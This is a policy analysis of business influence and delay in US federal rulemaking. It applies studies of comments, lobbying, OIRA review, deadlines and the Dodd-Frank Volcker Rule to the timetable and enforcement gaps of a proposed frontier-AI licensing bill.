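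The attendance figures are the most reliable of these because they come from a public log, but they don't show that the larger delegation won. The 29% figure has a more serious problem, because a controversial rule is likely to attract both meetings and changes. The center doesn't report how often reviews without lobbying ran late, so its evidence on delay is weak. It also interprets Haeder and Yackee's results as proof that OIRA weakens rules. That conclusion is plausible, since companies that lobby alone usually want less regulation, but a count of changed words can't confirm it.

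Companies may also hope to gain influence by hiring former officials. Dwidar and Thomas (2024), in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, expected to find that this works. They sampled 50 interest groups, most of them businesses or trade associations, and collected the 1,849 comments that these groups filed with 86 agencies between 2000 and 2016. Of the groups' 749 lobbyists, 418 had worked for the federal government. Dwidar and Thomas used plagiarism-detection software to count the words in each comment that reappeared in the final rule in matching phrases of at least six words.

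Groups that employed more of these former officials did no better, and groups whose lobbyists had worked in federal agencies, whatever their seniority, did no better either. Longer comments shared more language with the final rule, even after the researchers accounted for language that both had taken from the proposal. Dwidar and Thomas call the main result "genuinely surprising" and suggest that detailed argument may matter more than connections.

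The method works well for a group that proposes new wording but badly for a company that wants a requirement deleted, because a successful request to strike out a section leaves no shared text. Only 49 of the lobbyists were former agency employees, so there is little data on the people with the most relevant connections. Former officials may be more useful to clients before an agency publishes anything, when they can learn what it is planning and speak to the right person. The study also had to exclude rules that agencies withdrew, though these made up less than 2% of the proposals.

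### Evidence that agencies resist

Agencies often discuss a comment at length and then reject it. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 to see whether the binding text changed where an agency cited a comment. The text did not change in about two-thirds of cases, as both Tran and colleagues and Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, report. Agencies were especially likely to cite and then reject comments from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will survive in court while keeping control of the policy.

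Agencies have a duty to answer comments, and Levin (2025) explains that about a decade ago the Supreme Court described this duty as a procedural requirement in its own right. So a company can force an agency to spend weeks on its objection and gain only a delay.

Love's result shows that a long reply isn't necessarily a concession. But the remaining third of the citations did come with a change, and one altered threshold could matter more to a company than twenty rejected requests. A company that writes in to defend a lenient proposal also wins if the agency leaves the proposal alone.

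Large numbers of comments seem to achieve little. For *Lost in the Flood?*, Steven Balla and colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 2012 and 2016, in which organizations got their supporters to send identical or nearly identical letters. They cautioned in an early version of the paper that the data could not settle whether campaigns directly influenced rules. Tran and colleagues cite the published version for the finding that campaigns have little measurable influence. This is bad news for advocacy groups, whose main advantage over companies is often the number of people who agree with them. It doesn't show that agencies favor industry, because a form letter gives officials nothing new to consider, whoever sends it.

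Fan and Yao also studied the EPA and found only a weak link between comments and changes to proposed rules. They collected 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings from 2010 to 2022. For the 29 rulemakings with usable data, they used a language model to split the proposals into 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor emissions. Roughly 6,300 of these obligations changed before the final rule, but commenters had addressed only 684. Most of the changes must therefore have had another immediate cause, such as White House review, fear of a lawsuit or reconsideration by staff.

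Obligations that five or more commenters addressed changed 69% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. But that might be because some rules both attract many comments and change a lot. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, they could not distinguish the link from chance. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference.

These results are less reassuring than they look because the data lack the text of many comments. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments from the rulemakings they studied. Organizations often submit their comments as attachments, so when an obligation seems to have changed without any comment, a trade association may have written ten pages about it in a PDF.

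Scheffler argues in *Failure to Capture* (2020) that the whole literature says little about how large business influence is. Suppose businesses get what they want on 55% of their requests and other groups on 50%. With enough comments, a researcher could be very confident that the gap is real, but a reader still wouldn't know whether it mattered. The extra wins might all concern paperwork, or they might include the most expensive requirement in every rule. Few researchers have tried to put a value on such wins, apart from work such as the study of bank share prices after the Volcker Rule that Equitable Growth describes in *Can the financial benefit of lobbying be quantified?*

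Scheffler studied the Transportation Department's 2015 Tank Car Rule, which set safety standards for trains carrying crude oil and other flammable liquids. He found several limits on what businesses could achieve and concluded that they don't have anything like systematic control over federal rulemaking. His point about size seems right, and it applies equally to studies that find no influence. The case study is weaker evidence for his broader conclusion, because politicians and the public were watching this rule far more closely than most after an oil train derailed and killed 47 people in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in 2013. Someone who accepts Olson's theory would also expect companies to do badly under those conditions.

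### What companies submit about AI

Tran and colleagues published the closest evidence on AI in November 2026. They searched the Federal Register for notices about AI and kept 40 dockets (official files) from ten agencies. Each docket had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, as well as near-identical campaign letters, files without readable text, and attached reports and articles. This left 2,664 comments, of which businesses filed more than any other group.

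The researchers used language models to extract the sources cited in each comment, then checked the results against comments they had marked by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, government documents, legal materials and websites (including news stories and company blogs). They then compared the groups, adjusting for comment length, differences between dockets and organizations that commented more than once.

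Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals. Comments from trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments of the same length from businesses. The table gives the rate for each kind of source, with businesses set at 1. A dash means the researchers found no statistically clear difference from businesses.

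| Commenter | Research articles | Government documents | Legal materials | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8.2 | – | – | – |
| Government bodies | 5.6 | 3.4 | – | – |
| Civil society groups | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | – | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies achieve information capture through public comments alone. If they did, business comments would be expected to contain the most technical evidence, but they contained comparatively little. The researchers limit this conclusion to comments because AI companies have large advantages elsewhere, including in the media, direct lobbying and testimony to Congress. They also remark that companies that call for "evidence-based" policy supply less evidence than most other groups.

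The trade association row complicates this a little, because member companies may send short, general comments and leave the legal argument to their association. Counting the two separately would then understate what industry as a whole supplies.

The researchers also expected companies to cite their own work more than other commenters do, as earlier research on public health had found, but they found no reliable difference between the groups. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organization's work, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. If these organizations can steer officials towards their own research, then some critics of the industry can do so too.

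About 42% of citations to research articles were to preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. The share didn't differ reliably between groups. However, 64% of businesses' citations to their own staff's research were to preprints, compared with 38% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this as a lead for further study because it rests on only 117 business citations. Preprints are normal in AI, and their use here doesn't suggest that companies were hiding weak work. But an official with little technical training would find it harder to judge a company's claim if no outsider had checked it.

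Many of the 40 dockets were requests for information, in which an agency asks for views without proposing a rule, and many had produced no binding regulation. So Tran and colleagues could measure what commenters supplied but not how it affected rules. Officials may have ignored the universities' research articles and acted on a two-page letter from a developer.

The number of citations is also a poor measure of the knowledge that gives AI companies an advantage. A developer might explain in one paragraph, without citations, why a test for dangerous capabilities fails on its latest model. Nobody outside the company could check the claim, and it might influence a rule more than a long bibliography would. Wagner's theory is partly about volume, much of which the analysis removes by holding length constant and leaving out the appended reports.

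Companies may comment differently once an agency proposes a binding rule. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organized interests submitted massive comments that seemed intended to fill the record for a later lawsuit. A request for information imposes no duties, so companies have little to sue over and less reason to write such comments. The AI dockets therefore give a fair picture of how companies talk to agencies in the early stages, but they may be a poor guide to what the same companies would file on a licensing rule under the FRONTIER Act.

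### Problems the studies share

Researchers can only study the comments that people send. In many rulemakings, neither individual citizens nor groups representing the public submit any, according to Rossi and Stack (2023). When an agency hears from only one side, researchers can learn little about which side it would favor, even though companies may find it easiest to get what they want in those rulemakings.

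The studies also cover different kinds of rules. Yackee and Yackee studied rules that drew few comments, while Fan and Yao deliberately favored prominent rules, which may explain some of the disagreement between the optimistic and pessimistic findings. In one of their two main models, Dwidar and Thomas found that groups had more success on rules that attracted fewer comments, which fits Olson's theory. Both kinds of evidence could apply to the FRONTIER Act. Its first licensing rule would be national news, but only developers and a few specialists might comment on a later amendment to the definition of a modified model.

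Industry influence is harder to detect when an agency anticipates objections. Suppose agency staff want verifiers to inspect models during training but drop the idea before publishing a proposal because they expect developers to sue. The developers then oppose a reporting requirement in the proposal, and the agency keeps it. A researcher who compares the proposed and final rules will count this as a loss for industry, even though the companies avoided the requirement they feared most.

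Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese looked for this kind of retreat in data from 69 federal agencies between 2008 and 2014. They found that agencies issued fewer proposals when businesses lobbied them more. An increase of one standard deviation in lobbying was associated with a 25% decline in proposals, according to *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* in The Regulatory Review. When businesses opposed a published proposal and had spent heavily on lobbying the agency before publication, the agency was almost certain to withdraw it. Acs and Coglianese think that lobbying works partly as a threat, because officials learn from it that a company has the money and determination to fight.

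Their data can't rule out other explanations, such as agencies turning to less controversial work when the economy is weak. By contrast, Walters (2019) found little sign of capture at the same early stage, in a study of petitions that asked three agencies to start rulemakings between 2000 and 2016. In any case, an agency would have less freedom to stay silent under the FRONTIER Act, which orders it to issue three sets of regulations, though it could still propose weak ones.

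Even a researcher with every draft would have to decide which changes matter. An agency can remove a legal duty by replacing "must" with "may", or rewrite a whole page for clarity without changing what anyone has to do. Fan and Yao tested how well software classifies such changes. Their program had labeled 58 of the most discussed obligations as lightly edited. They then read the texts themselves, asking whether the new wording would require a company to behave differently, and left only 15 obligations in that category. This casts doubt on other studies that measure influence by counting shared or altered text, including those of Haeder and Yackee and of Dwidar and Thomas.

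None of these studies measured whether a change improved the rule, so their results don't distinguish corrections from unjustified concessions. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. That response is consistent with comments correcting mistakes, but Wagner would also expect it, because companies own much of the data.

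In a better study, independent experts would judge each request before they knew what the agency had done with it. If companies won 60% of the requests that the experts endorsed and 20% of those they rejected, most people would find that encouraging. Equal success rates would suggest that agencies were giving way to pressure or couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one.

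## How long rules take and what deadlines do

Estimates of how long rules take differ widely because researchers count from different starting points. The Federal Register prints the date of every proposed and final rule, which should make delay easier to measure than influence, but agency staff may work on a subject for years before they publish anything.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed 16 rules from four agencies, using officials' best estimates of when work had begun. Rules took just over a year on average at the Securities and Exchange Commission, just over three years at the Transportation Department, five and a half at the EPA, and seven at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covered 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)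 issued between 1981 and 2010. These took from 15 months to 19 years, measured from the first public sign of work, such as a request for information.

*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) reports that Wagner, Barnes and Peters timed ninety EPA standards for toxic air emissions. The advocacy group Public Citizen timed economically significant rules, roughly those with an annual effect of $100 million or more. It counted from the day a rule first appeared on the government's published agenda, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The table gives the averages in years.

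| Rules | Before the proposal | Proposal to final rule | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 rules from four agencies (GAO, 2009) | 2.6 | 1.6 | just over 4 |
| 58 workplace standards (GAO, 2012) | 4.5 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| 90 EPA air standards (Wagner and colleagues) | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Economically significant rules (Public Citizen) | – | – | 2.5 |

Public Citizen's figure is the lowest, probably in part because an agency can do a lot of work before it lists a rule. The average also depends on which rules a researcher counts. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objected to leaving out rules that an agency had published before listing them. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, leaving them out raised the average from 197 days to 376.

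None of these figures runs from the day a statute passed, so the public will wait longer than the table suggests if an agency is slow to start work on a new law.

In studies that timed both stages, agencies spent longer on the proposal than on everything after it. Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, blames the courts for this. Courts require a proposal to foreshadow the final rule and expect it to disclose the data behind that rule. An agency therefore tries to settle the main questions before it publishes anything, partly in private meetings that regulated companies dominate. A shorter comment period would cut a few weeks from a process that usually takes years.

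The figures give little indication of who caused the delay. Officials and outside experts told GAO that OSHA was slow because of procedures added since 1980, changing priorities and unusually demanding court review. OSHA must also show that a standard is feasible in each industry it covers, and its staff can generally visit workplaces for this purpose only if the employers agree. Companies may have delayed some of these rules, but an agency could take just as long over a complicated rule that nobody opposed.

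### Has procedure slowed agencies down?

The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that rulemaking had "ossified" because Congress, the White House and the courts had added so many requirements that agencies took years to write a rule or avoided writing one. Richard Pierce, another administrative lawyer, agrees and puts most of the blame on judges. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires only a "concise general" explanation of a final rule. Courts came to expect an answer to every serious objection, and Pierce notes that the explanation of a major rule now runs to hundreds of pages.

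Statistical studies have mostly not found that procedural requirements slow rulemaking. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) recounts that Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong examined 150 EPA rules in 1992 and found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly. It also concluded that procedural requirements might speed rules up, although this effect seemed to weaken or reverse as a proposal aged.

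An agency that expects close review may prepare more thoroughly before it publishes a proposal. This would shorten the time from proposal to final rule, even if the whole process took longer. That seems more likely than extra paperwork making officials work faster.

In 2012 the Yackees studied a longer period, using 2,718 rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. They compared rules issued up to 1975 with later ones, on the theory that ossification had set in around then, and found only a small difference in speed. The department finished most rules within a year of proposing them and the vast majority within two.

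Pierce replied that the Yackees had tested the wrong claim. He accepted that agencies can quickly finish the uncontroversial rules, which make up most of the thousands they issue each year. His concern was the hundred or so economically significant rules, where the stakes are high and somebody is likely to sue. He also objected that the Yackees had ignored the years agencies spend on a rule before proposing it, and that 1975 was a poor dividing line. Appeals courts had imposed some of the heaviest burdens before then, and the Supreme Court removed some of those burdens in 1973 and 1978.

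Pierce is right that an average dominated by routine rules reveals little about contested ones. But he overreaches when he suggests that most of the Interior rules really took six to eight years. He gets that figure by applying to them the ratio from the EPA's air standards, where the early stage was more than twice as long as the later one. There is no reason to think a minor Interior rule needed years of preparation because a standard for toxic emissions did.

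He admits that his own evidence on major rules is thin too. Most studies covered only one or a few rulemakings, and he called for a systematic one. Even a systematic study might not show whether controversial rules are slow because procedure is burdensome or because people disagree about them, since the rules that attract the most procedure also attract the most disagreement. And no study of finished rules can count the ones that agencies never attempted, which was half of McGarity's complaint.

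The EPA and FDA figures are a better guide to the FRONTIER Act's licensing rule than the Interior ones, because the rule would be new, technical and expensive for a few companies that can afford to fight it. The Yackees' results may apply to the minor updates that could follow the annual review of the framework requirements. The SEC's record is a reason for some caution about the comparison with the EPA and FDA, because its four rules took about a year on average even though it regulates rich and well-organized companies. A newly created office in the Commerce Department would have no rulemaking record.

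### What a deadline changes

Congress often tries to hurry an agency by writing a deadline into the statute. According to *A Race for the Regs*, when one party controls Congress and the White House, its legislators set deadlines to get the rules finished while they can still supervise the agency, before an election brings in people with other views. On this account, a deadline protects the bargain behind a law, as do the procedures that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described.

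Mandatory wording and deadlines both seem to help. Yackee reports in her 2019 review of the research that agencies are more likely to finish a rule when the statute says they "must" write it than when it says they "may". She and Stéphane Lavertu found in 2014 that agencies were more likely to complete a proposed rule if it had a deadline, and the Yackees found in 2010 that deadlines shortened the time from proposal to final rule. But Lavertu and Yackee also found that agencies with deadlines were no better at predicting when they would finish, so a company or would-be verifier could not safely plan around the date in the statute.

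OSHA also issued standards faster when Congress or a court had set a timetable. The nine of the 58 standards with timetables took about 55 months on average, roughly half as long as the others. The deadlines may not explain the whole gap, since Congress tends to set them for problems it considers urgent. For at least three of the nine, Congress had also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures, such as a comment period.

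One of the quick rules had the same 180-day deadline as the FRONTIER Act. In October 1992 Congress gave OSHA 180 days to issue a rule protecting construction workers from lead, and OSHA published it on 4 May 1993, about a week late. But Congress had removed the slowest step by calling for an "interim final" rule, which OSHA could issue without first taking comments. It had also settled much of the substance by telling OSHA to match the protection in existing federal housing guidelines. The FRONTIER Act keeps notice and comment, and it leaves the agency to work out what an adequate assessment is.

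Speed also has drawbacks. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell argued that a deadline can affect how an agency decides as well as when. Staff who are short of time may gather less evidence, skip public participation, or neglect other work. Officials told GAO that agencies sometimes set other rules aside when a new mandate arrives. With three sets of regulations due on the same day, the Under Secretary might reasonably finish the two easier ones before the licensing rule.

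It is hard to say whether a rushed rule would favor industry. Officials with no time to run their own tests would have to rely on what developers told them. But a short timetable leaves less time for private meetings before the proposal, where Pierce thinks companies do best. A clear instruction from Congress may also help an agency resist pressure. In an earlier study of 40 rules, Yackee found that agencies responded less to interest groups when their authority from Congress was clear. The FRONTIER Act clearly requires the Under Secretary to write the rules but is much less clear about what they should contain.

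### Suing a late agency

Agencies often miss deadlines, as financial regulators did after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A few statutes contain a "hammer", a fallback requirement that takes effect automatically if the agency is late. Usually, though, a missed deadline has no automatic consequence, and someone has to sue to enforce it.

The 1946 Act allows a court to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, considers how long the delay has lasted, whether Congress set a timetable, whether human health is at stake and what other work an order would displace. It may refuse to order action even when an agency has missed a statutory deadline. In 1991 the court agreed that the FDA had broken a 180-day statutory deadline for deciding a company's applications to sell generic drugs, but refused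 to order a decision because that would only have moved the company ahead of others in the same queue. Some other appeals courts require judges to order action once a statutory deadline has passed.

The remedy can also be slow. In 1993 Public Citizen and a union asked OSHA for a stricter limit on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. A federal appeals court declined to intervene in 1998, then ruled in 2002 that the delay had become unreasonable. OSHA published the final rule in February 2006, more than twelve years after the request. Congress had set no deadline for that rule, so a plaintiff under the FRONTIER Act would have a stronger case. Even a successful plaintiff normally gets only a new deadline, because the court orders the agency to act without telling it what the rule should contain.

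Finding a plaintiff might be difficult too. Pierce points out that courts always let a regulated company challenge a rule that costs it money, but often turn away people who would benefit from a rule the agency has not issued. A court might therefore refuse to hear a case brought by a member of the public worried about catastrophic risk. An organization that wanted to become a licensed verifier would have a better claim, since it would be losing business every month, but it might hesitate to sue the office that would soon decide on its application.

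### The 180 days, step by step

The FRONTIER Act's timetable is tight, by a rough calculation. OIRA's formal reviews typically last about 60 days but can exceed 120, despite a normal limit of 90 days, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*. Recent data suggest that review times haven't changed much. Capstone's *The Courts, the Calendar, and the Cost of Trump's Regulatory Ambition* reports that they were similar in President Trump's first year back in office and President Biden's first year, although reviews tend to be faster in an administration's first year.

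A 180-day deadline leaves agency staff no time to write the rule or read the comments, because two 60-day reviews and a 60-day comment period take up all 180 days.

The table compares a rushed timetable with a more ordinary one, in days. The drafting and revision times are assumptions. The ordinary timetable uses the full 90 days for each review and allows 17 days for publication, about the average gap the Cato Institute found between approval and publication. At the EPA that gap was almost 46 days.

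| Step | Rushed | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the proposal | 45 | 180 |
| First OIRA review | 15 | 90 |
| Publish the proposal | 5 | 17 |
| Comment period | 30 | 60 |
| Answer comments and revise | 45 | 180 |
| Second OIRA review | 15 | 90 |
| Publish the final rule | 5 | 17 |
| **Time to issue the rule** | **160** | **634** |
| Wait before it takes effect | 60 | 60 |
| **Time to binding effect** | **220** | **694** |

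The agency could therefore meet the deadline, since the bill only requires it to issue the rules within 180 days. But OIRA would have to finish each review in about two weeks, and the staff would have six weeks to answer technical objections from some of the richest companies in the world. Those companies could then argue in court that the answers were inadequate. Even the ordinary timetable is less than half as long as the average in GAO's 2009 review.

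If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the rules would be due on 28 December 2027. On the ordinary timetable, the agency would issue them in late March 2029, about two months after the next presidential inauguration, and a new administration could rewrite them or start again. Finished rules could also face delay. GAO noted in 2009 that whenever the White House had changed parties since 1981, the incoming administration had asked agencies to delay rules issued at the end of the previous one.

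Verification would come even later, because the bill sets no deadline for granting the first license and gives developers a year after that to hire a verifier. If the first license took six months, developers would have until about August 2029 on the rushed timetable and until late 2030 on the ordinary one. So even if the agency did everything on time, a very large developer might not need a verifier until two years after enactment.

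### What would happen if the rules were late

Several duties in the U.S. House of Representatives bill would begin whether or not the rules were ready:

| Duty | When it begins | Effect of late rules |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | On enactment | Developers judge for themselves which modifications are substantial |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | After one year | The framework faces no agency minimum |
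| Annual outside audit of compliance with the framework | After one year | Little, since these auditors need no license |
| Registration with the Commerce Department | After one year | Little, if the department has set up a form and a fee |
| Verification of "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation | One year after the first suitable license | The duty does not begin |

A developer would thus face some outside scrutiny even if the Under Secretary never issued a licensing rule. The annual auditor would have access to the company's records and staff, and the company would have to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. But the auditor would mainly check whether the developer had followed its own framework, and only the licensed verifiers would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit every year.

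Incident reporting has a smaller gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, but the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up the system for receiving those reports. Until that system exists, the developer would have no official channel for the report, although it must still tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the incident threatens death or serious injury.

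State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties, and might do so when federal officials were reluctant. But the bill lets them bring cases only if they have opted in under regulations from the Under Secretary, who does not have to issue those regulations and has no deadline for doing so. A court might allow an attorney general to opt in without them, but a developer facing a state lawsuit would argue against that.

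The clause displacing state law, by contrast, has no delayed start. It stops states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" as well as adopting them, and Trahan's office has named SB 53 as a target of the clause. California might argue that SB 53 survives because it is already in force and therefore not new. If the sponsors' reading prevailed, the state framework duty would end before the federal one began, even if the agency met every deadline.

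A late licensing rule would prolong a different gap. By then, federal duties on frameworks, audits and reporting would have replaced much of what the states required, but no state could require independent verification of catastrophic-risk measures in the meantime. A developer that wanted to avoid such verification would already be protected from state law and could only gain from further delay. Some developers might still prefer a prompt rule because they want certainty or expect to pass more easily than their rivals.

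Delay could also improve the rule, since a licensing standard written in six months might lock in poor testing methods or exclude good verifiers. Congress could give the agency more time without rewarding companies for delay, for example by keeping state auditing requirements in force until the first verifier was ready to accept clients.

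## The Dodd-Frank record in financial regulation

Congress relied heavily on agency rulemaking after the 2008 financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 is 848 pages long, yet agencies had to write about 400 rules before all of it could work. It is a close comparison for an AI framework statute because a disaster had alarmed the public, important terms in the law were vague, and the companies it covered were rich and understood their business better than officials did. If anything, Dodd-Frank had better prospects than the FRONTIER Act would have, because most of the financial agencies already had large staffs and decades of experience.

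The figures in the table come from the law firm Davis Polk, which kept a running count of the rules. The 2011 figures are its projection for the first anniversary, published in InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011). The later figures come from its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), *Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), *Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and six-year *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

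| July of | Rules required | Final | Deadlines passed | Of those, still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about 400 | 49 | – | 131 |
| 2012 | 398 | 123 (31%) | 221 | 136 (62%) |
| 2013 | 398 | 158 (40%) | 279 | 172 (62%) |
| 2014 | 398 | 208 (52%) | 280 | 127 (45%) |
| 2016 | 390 | 274 (70%) | 271 | 61 (23%) |

Davis Polk stopped counting a deadline as missed once the rule was final, however late. The last column therefore makes the agencies look more punctual than they were. Of the 279 deadlines that had passed by July 2013, the agencies had finalized the rules for 107, some of them late, so they met at most 38% of the deadlines.

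Diane Katz of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought the backlog showed that the law was unworkable. When she wrote *Dodd-Frank* (2013), agencies had missed 63% of deadlines. Congress deserves some of the blame. Of the 131 deadlines missed in the first year, 105 fell within about three weeks, because so many rules were due on the law's anniversary. Agencies with that workload would have been late even if no bank had lobbied them.

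Some agencies were also faster than others. By July 2014 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, had finished 50 of its 60 rules, according to Dodd-Frank Update's *Dodd-Frank by the numbers*. The banking regulators had finished 70 of 135 and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 42 of 95. Many of the same banks lobbied all of them. The CFTC's chair at the time, Gary Gensler, pushed hard for quick rules, which fits Potter's view that an agency's own commitment matters. The SEC had also lost an early Dodd-Frank case in court.

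Agencies have finished many, but not all, of the remaining rules since 2016. Congress gave regulators nine months to restrict bonuses that encourage excessive risk at financial companies. They proposed a rule in 2011 and again in 2016, and some of them made a third proposal in 2024. They still do not appear to have issued a final rule.

### The Volcker Rule before its proposal

The best-studied Dodd-Frank rule is the Volcker Rule, which bans banks from trading for their own profit and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. The Obama administration resisted the idea at first, according to Kimberly Krawiec's *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), but endorsed it in January 2010, two days after Democrats lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts amid public anger over bank bailouts. Scott Brown, the Republican who won that seat, later supplied a vote the bill needed, reportedly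 in return for an exemption that let banks put up to 3% of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds. Congress had therefore already weakened the rule before agencies began writing the regulations.

The statute bans "proprietary trading", which roughly means buying something for the bank's own account mainly to resell it "in the near term". Congress didn't specify how soon that is. It also wrote nine exceptions, including one for hedging and one for market making, in which a bank buys and sells to serve its customers.

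Market making is hard to tell apart from speculation. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell $50 million of bonds and no other buyer is available. A bank buys them, holds them for a week and sells them at a profit. The trade is legal if the bank was serving the fund, but may be illegal if the trader bought the bonds because they looked cheap, and the records could look identical in both cases.

Several banks closed their separate proprietary trading desks, or announced that they would, before any rule existed, so a principle alone can evidently change behavior. But these desks had probably earned only about 3% of the banks' revenue, and similar trading could continue on the desks that served customers.

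Shortly after Dodd-Frank passed, five agencies began publishing logs of their meetings about it, although the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require such logs. Krawiec used them to study the 15 months before the agencies proposed the Volcker Rule. Financial companies, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for 93.1% of the meetings. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27. Everyone outside the industry, including unions, public interest groups, the two senators who sponsored the provision and Volcker, had a total of 31.

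These figures count each organization at a meeting separately, so one session with four unions counts as four meetings. The 93% is a share of attendance and may not match the share of officials' time.

Before the agencies drafted the rule, a council of regulators asked for comments and received roughly 8,000, of which 91% were copies of one form letter. People who wrote their own letters used 86 words on average, while SIFMA, the main trade association for securities firms, sent 19,500. Many of the individual writers were furious with the banks, but their letters didn't help officials with the definitions.

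Krawiec also looked for companies that might have argued against the banks. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks, so they had a reason to want a strict ban, but they mostly lobbied for a narrow one because they wanted banks to keep investing in them. Large institutional investors, whom the rule was partly meant to protect from conflicts of interest, hardly took part. Rivalry within an industry is an unreliable substitute for lobbying by public interest groups.

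Krawiec says her data show attempts at influence but not whether they worked. A review in Jotwell nevertheless counts her article among studies finding that rulemaking is systematically biased towards regulated firms. The meeting logs show only that officials heard mainly from one side during the period when agencies make many of their most important choices, not whether they believed what they heard.

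The proposal released in October 2011 did not look like the banks' work. The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* reported that SIFMA's president called it "unworkable" and warned that investors would find it harder to trade. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2011) complained, by contrast, that its 298 pages drew too few bright lines between legal and illegal trades. The proposal might have been even stricter without the meetings.

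### From the 2011 proposal to the 2020 revisions

The final rule was due in October 2011, but the agencies only published their proposal that month. They finished the rule on 10 December 2013, more than two years late. Congress had provided that the ban would take effect in July 2012 even without a rule, but this was a weak threat because banks had a two-year transition period, which the Federal Reserve could extend (Silver 2012, *Volcker Rule comments*). When the agencies issued the final rule, the Federal Reserve gave banks another year, until July 2015.

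Libgober and Carpenter (*Lobbying with Lawyers*, 2018) read summaries of the rule by 11 law and consulting firms to find out what had changed. These firms had good reason to notice whatever mattered to their clients, and most put market making first.

Appendix B of the proposal listed ways to distinguish market making from speculation, such as how much of a desk's revenue came from customers' fees. It presumed some trades to be illegal unless the bank could persuade its regulator otherwise. In its comment letter, Morgan Stanley asked the agencies to "Delete Appendix B", and they did. The law firm Morgan Lewis called the deletion "a significant accommodation to industry concerns".

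Goldman Sachs wanted a "neutral and adaptable" rule that regulators would refine over several years. Other large banks also preferred guidance and principles to fixed requirements. Libgober and Carpenter suggest that this approach would have let the banks shape the details later, through their supervisors. A company in constant contact with its regulator may prefer principles, even though companies often complain that principles are unclear.

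The final rule became stricter in other places. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades it had described as hedging, an episode known as the London Whale. The agencies then tightened the hedging exemption. The table traces the main provisions through the later revisions.

| Provision | 2011 proposal | 2013 final rule | 2019 and 2020 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | Detailed criteria in Appendix B | Looser: no appendix, fewer measurements | Looser: trades within a bank's own risk limits presumed legal |
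| Hedging | Hedge must be reasonably correlated with a risk | Stricter: bank must show that it reduces a specific risk | Looser: less proof needed |
| Foreign government bonds | No exemption | Looser: limited exemption | Little change |
| Restricted funds | Very broad definition | Looser: excludes joint ventures and wholly owned subsidiaries | Looser: excludes credit and venture capital funds |
| Annual attestation by chief executive | Not required | Stricter: required at large banks | Looser: only the largest traders |

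One of the 2019 changes would be easy to miss in a comparison of the texts because both versions use a 60-day threshold. Under the 2013 rule, regulators presumed that a position held for less than 60 days was proprietary trading unless the bank showed otherwise. The revised rule removed that burden of proof for short trades and added a presumption that a position held for 60 days or more was not proprietary trading.

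Some companies later won what they had failed to get in 2013. Goldman asked for an exclusion for credit funds in February 2012 (Libgober 2020, *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*), and the agencies granted one in 2020. The American Bankers Association told Federal Reserve staff in January 2012 that the rule would burden small banks, and in 2018 Congress exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Comparing only the 2011 and 2013 texts would make both requests look like failures.

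The core of the rule has survived so far. It still bars large American banks from running trading desks solely to bet their own money on short-term price movements.

### What share prices reveal

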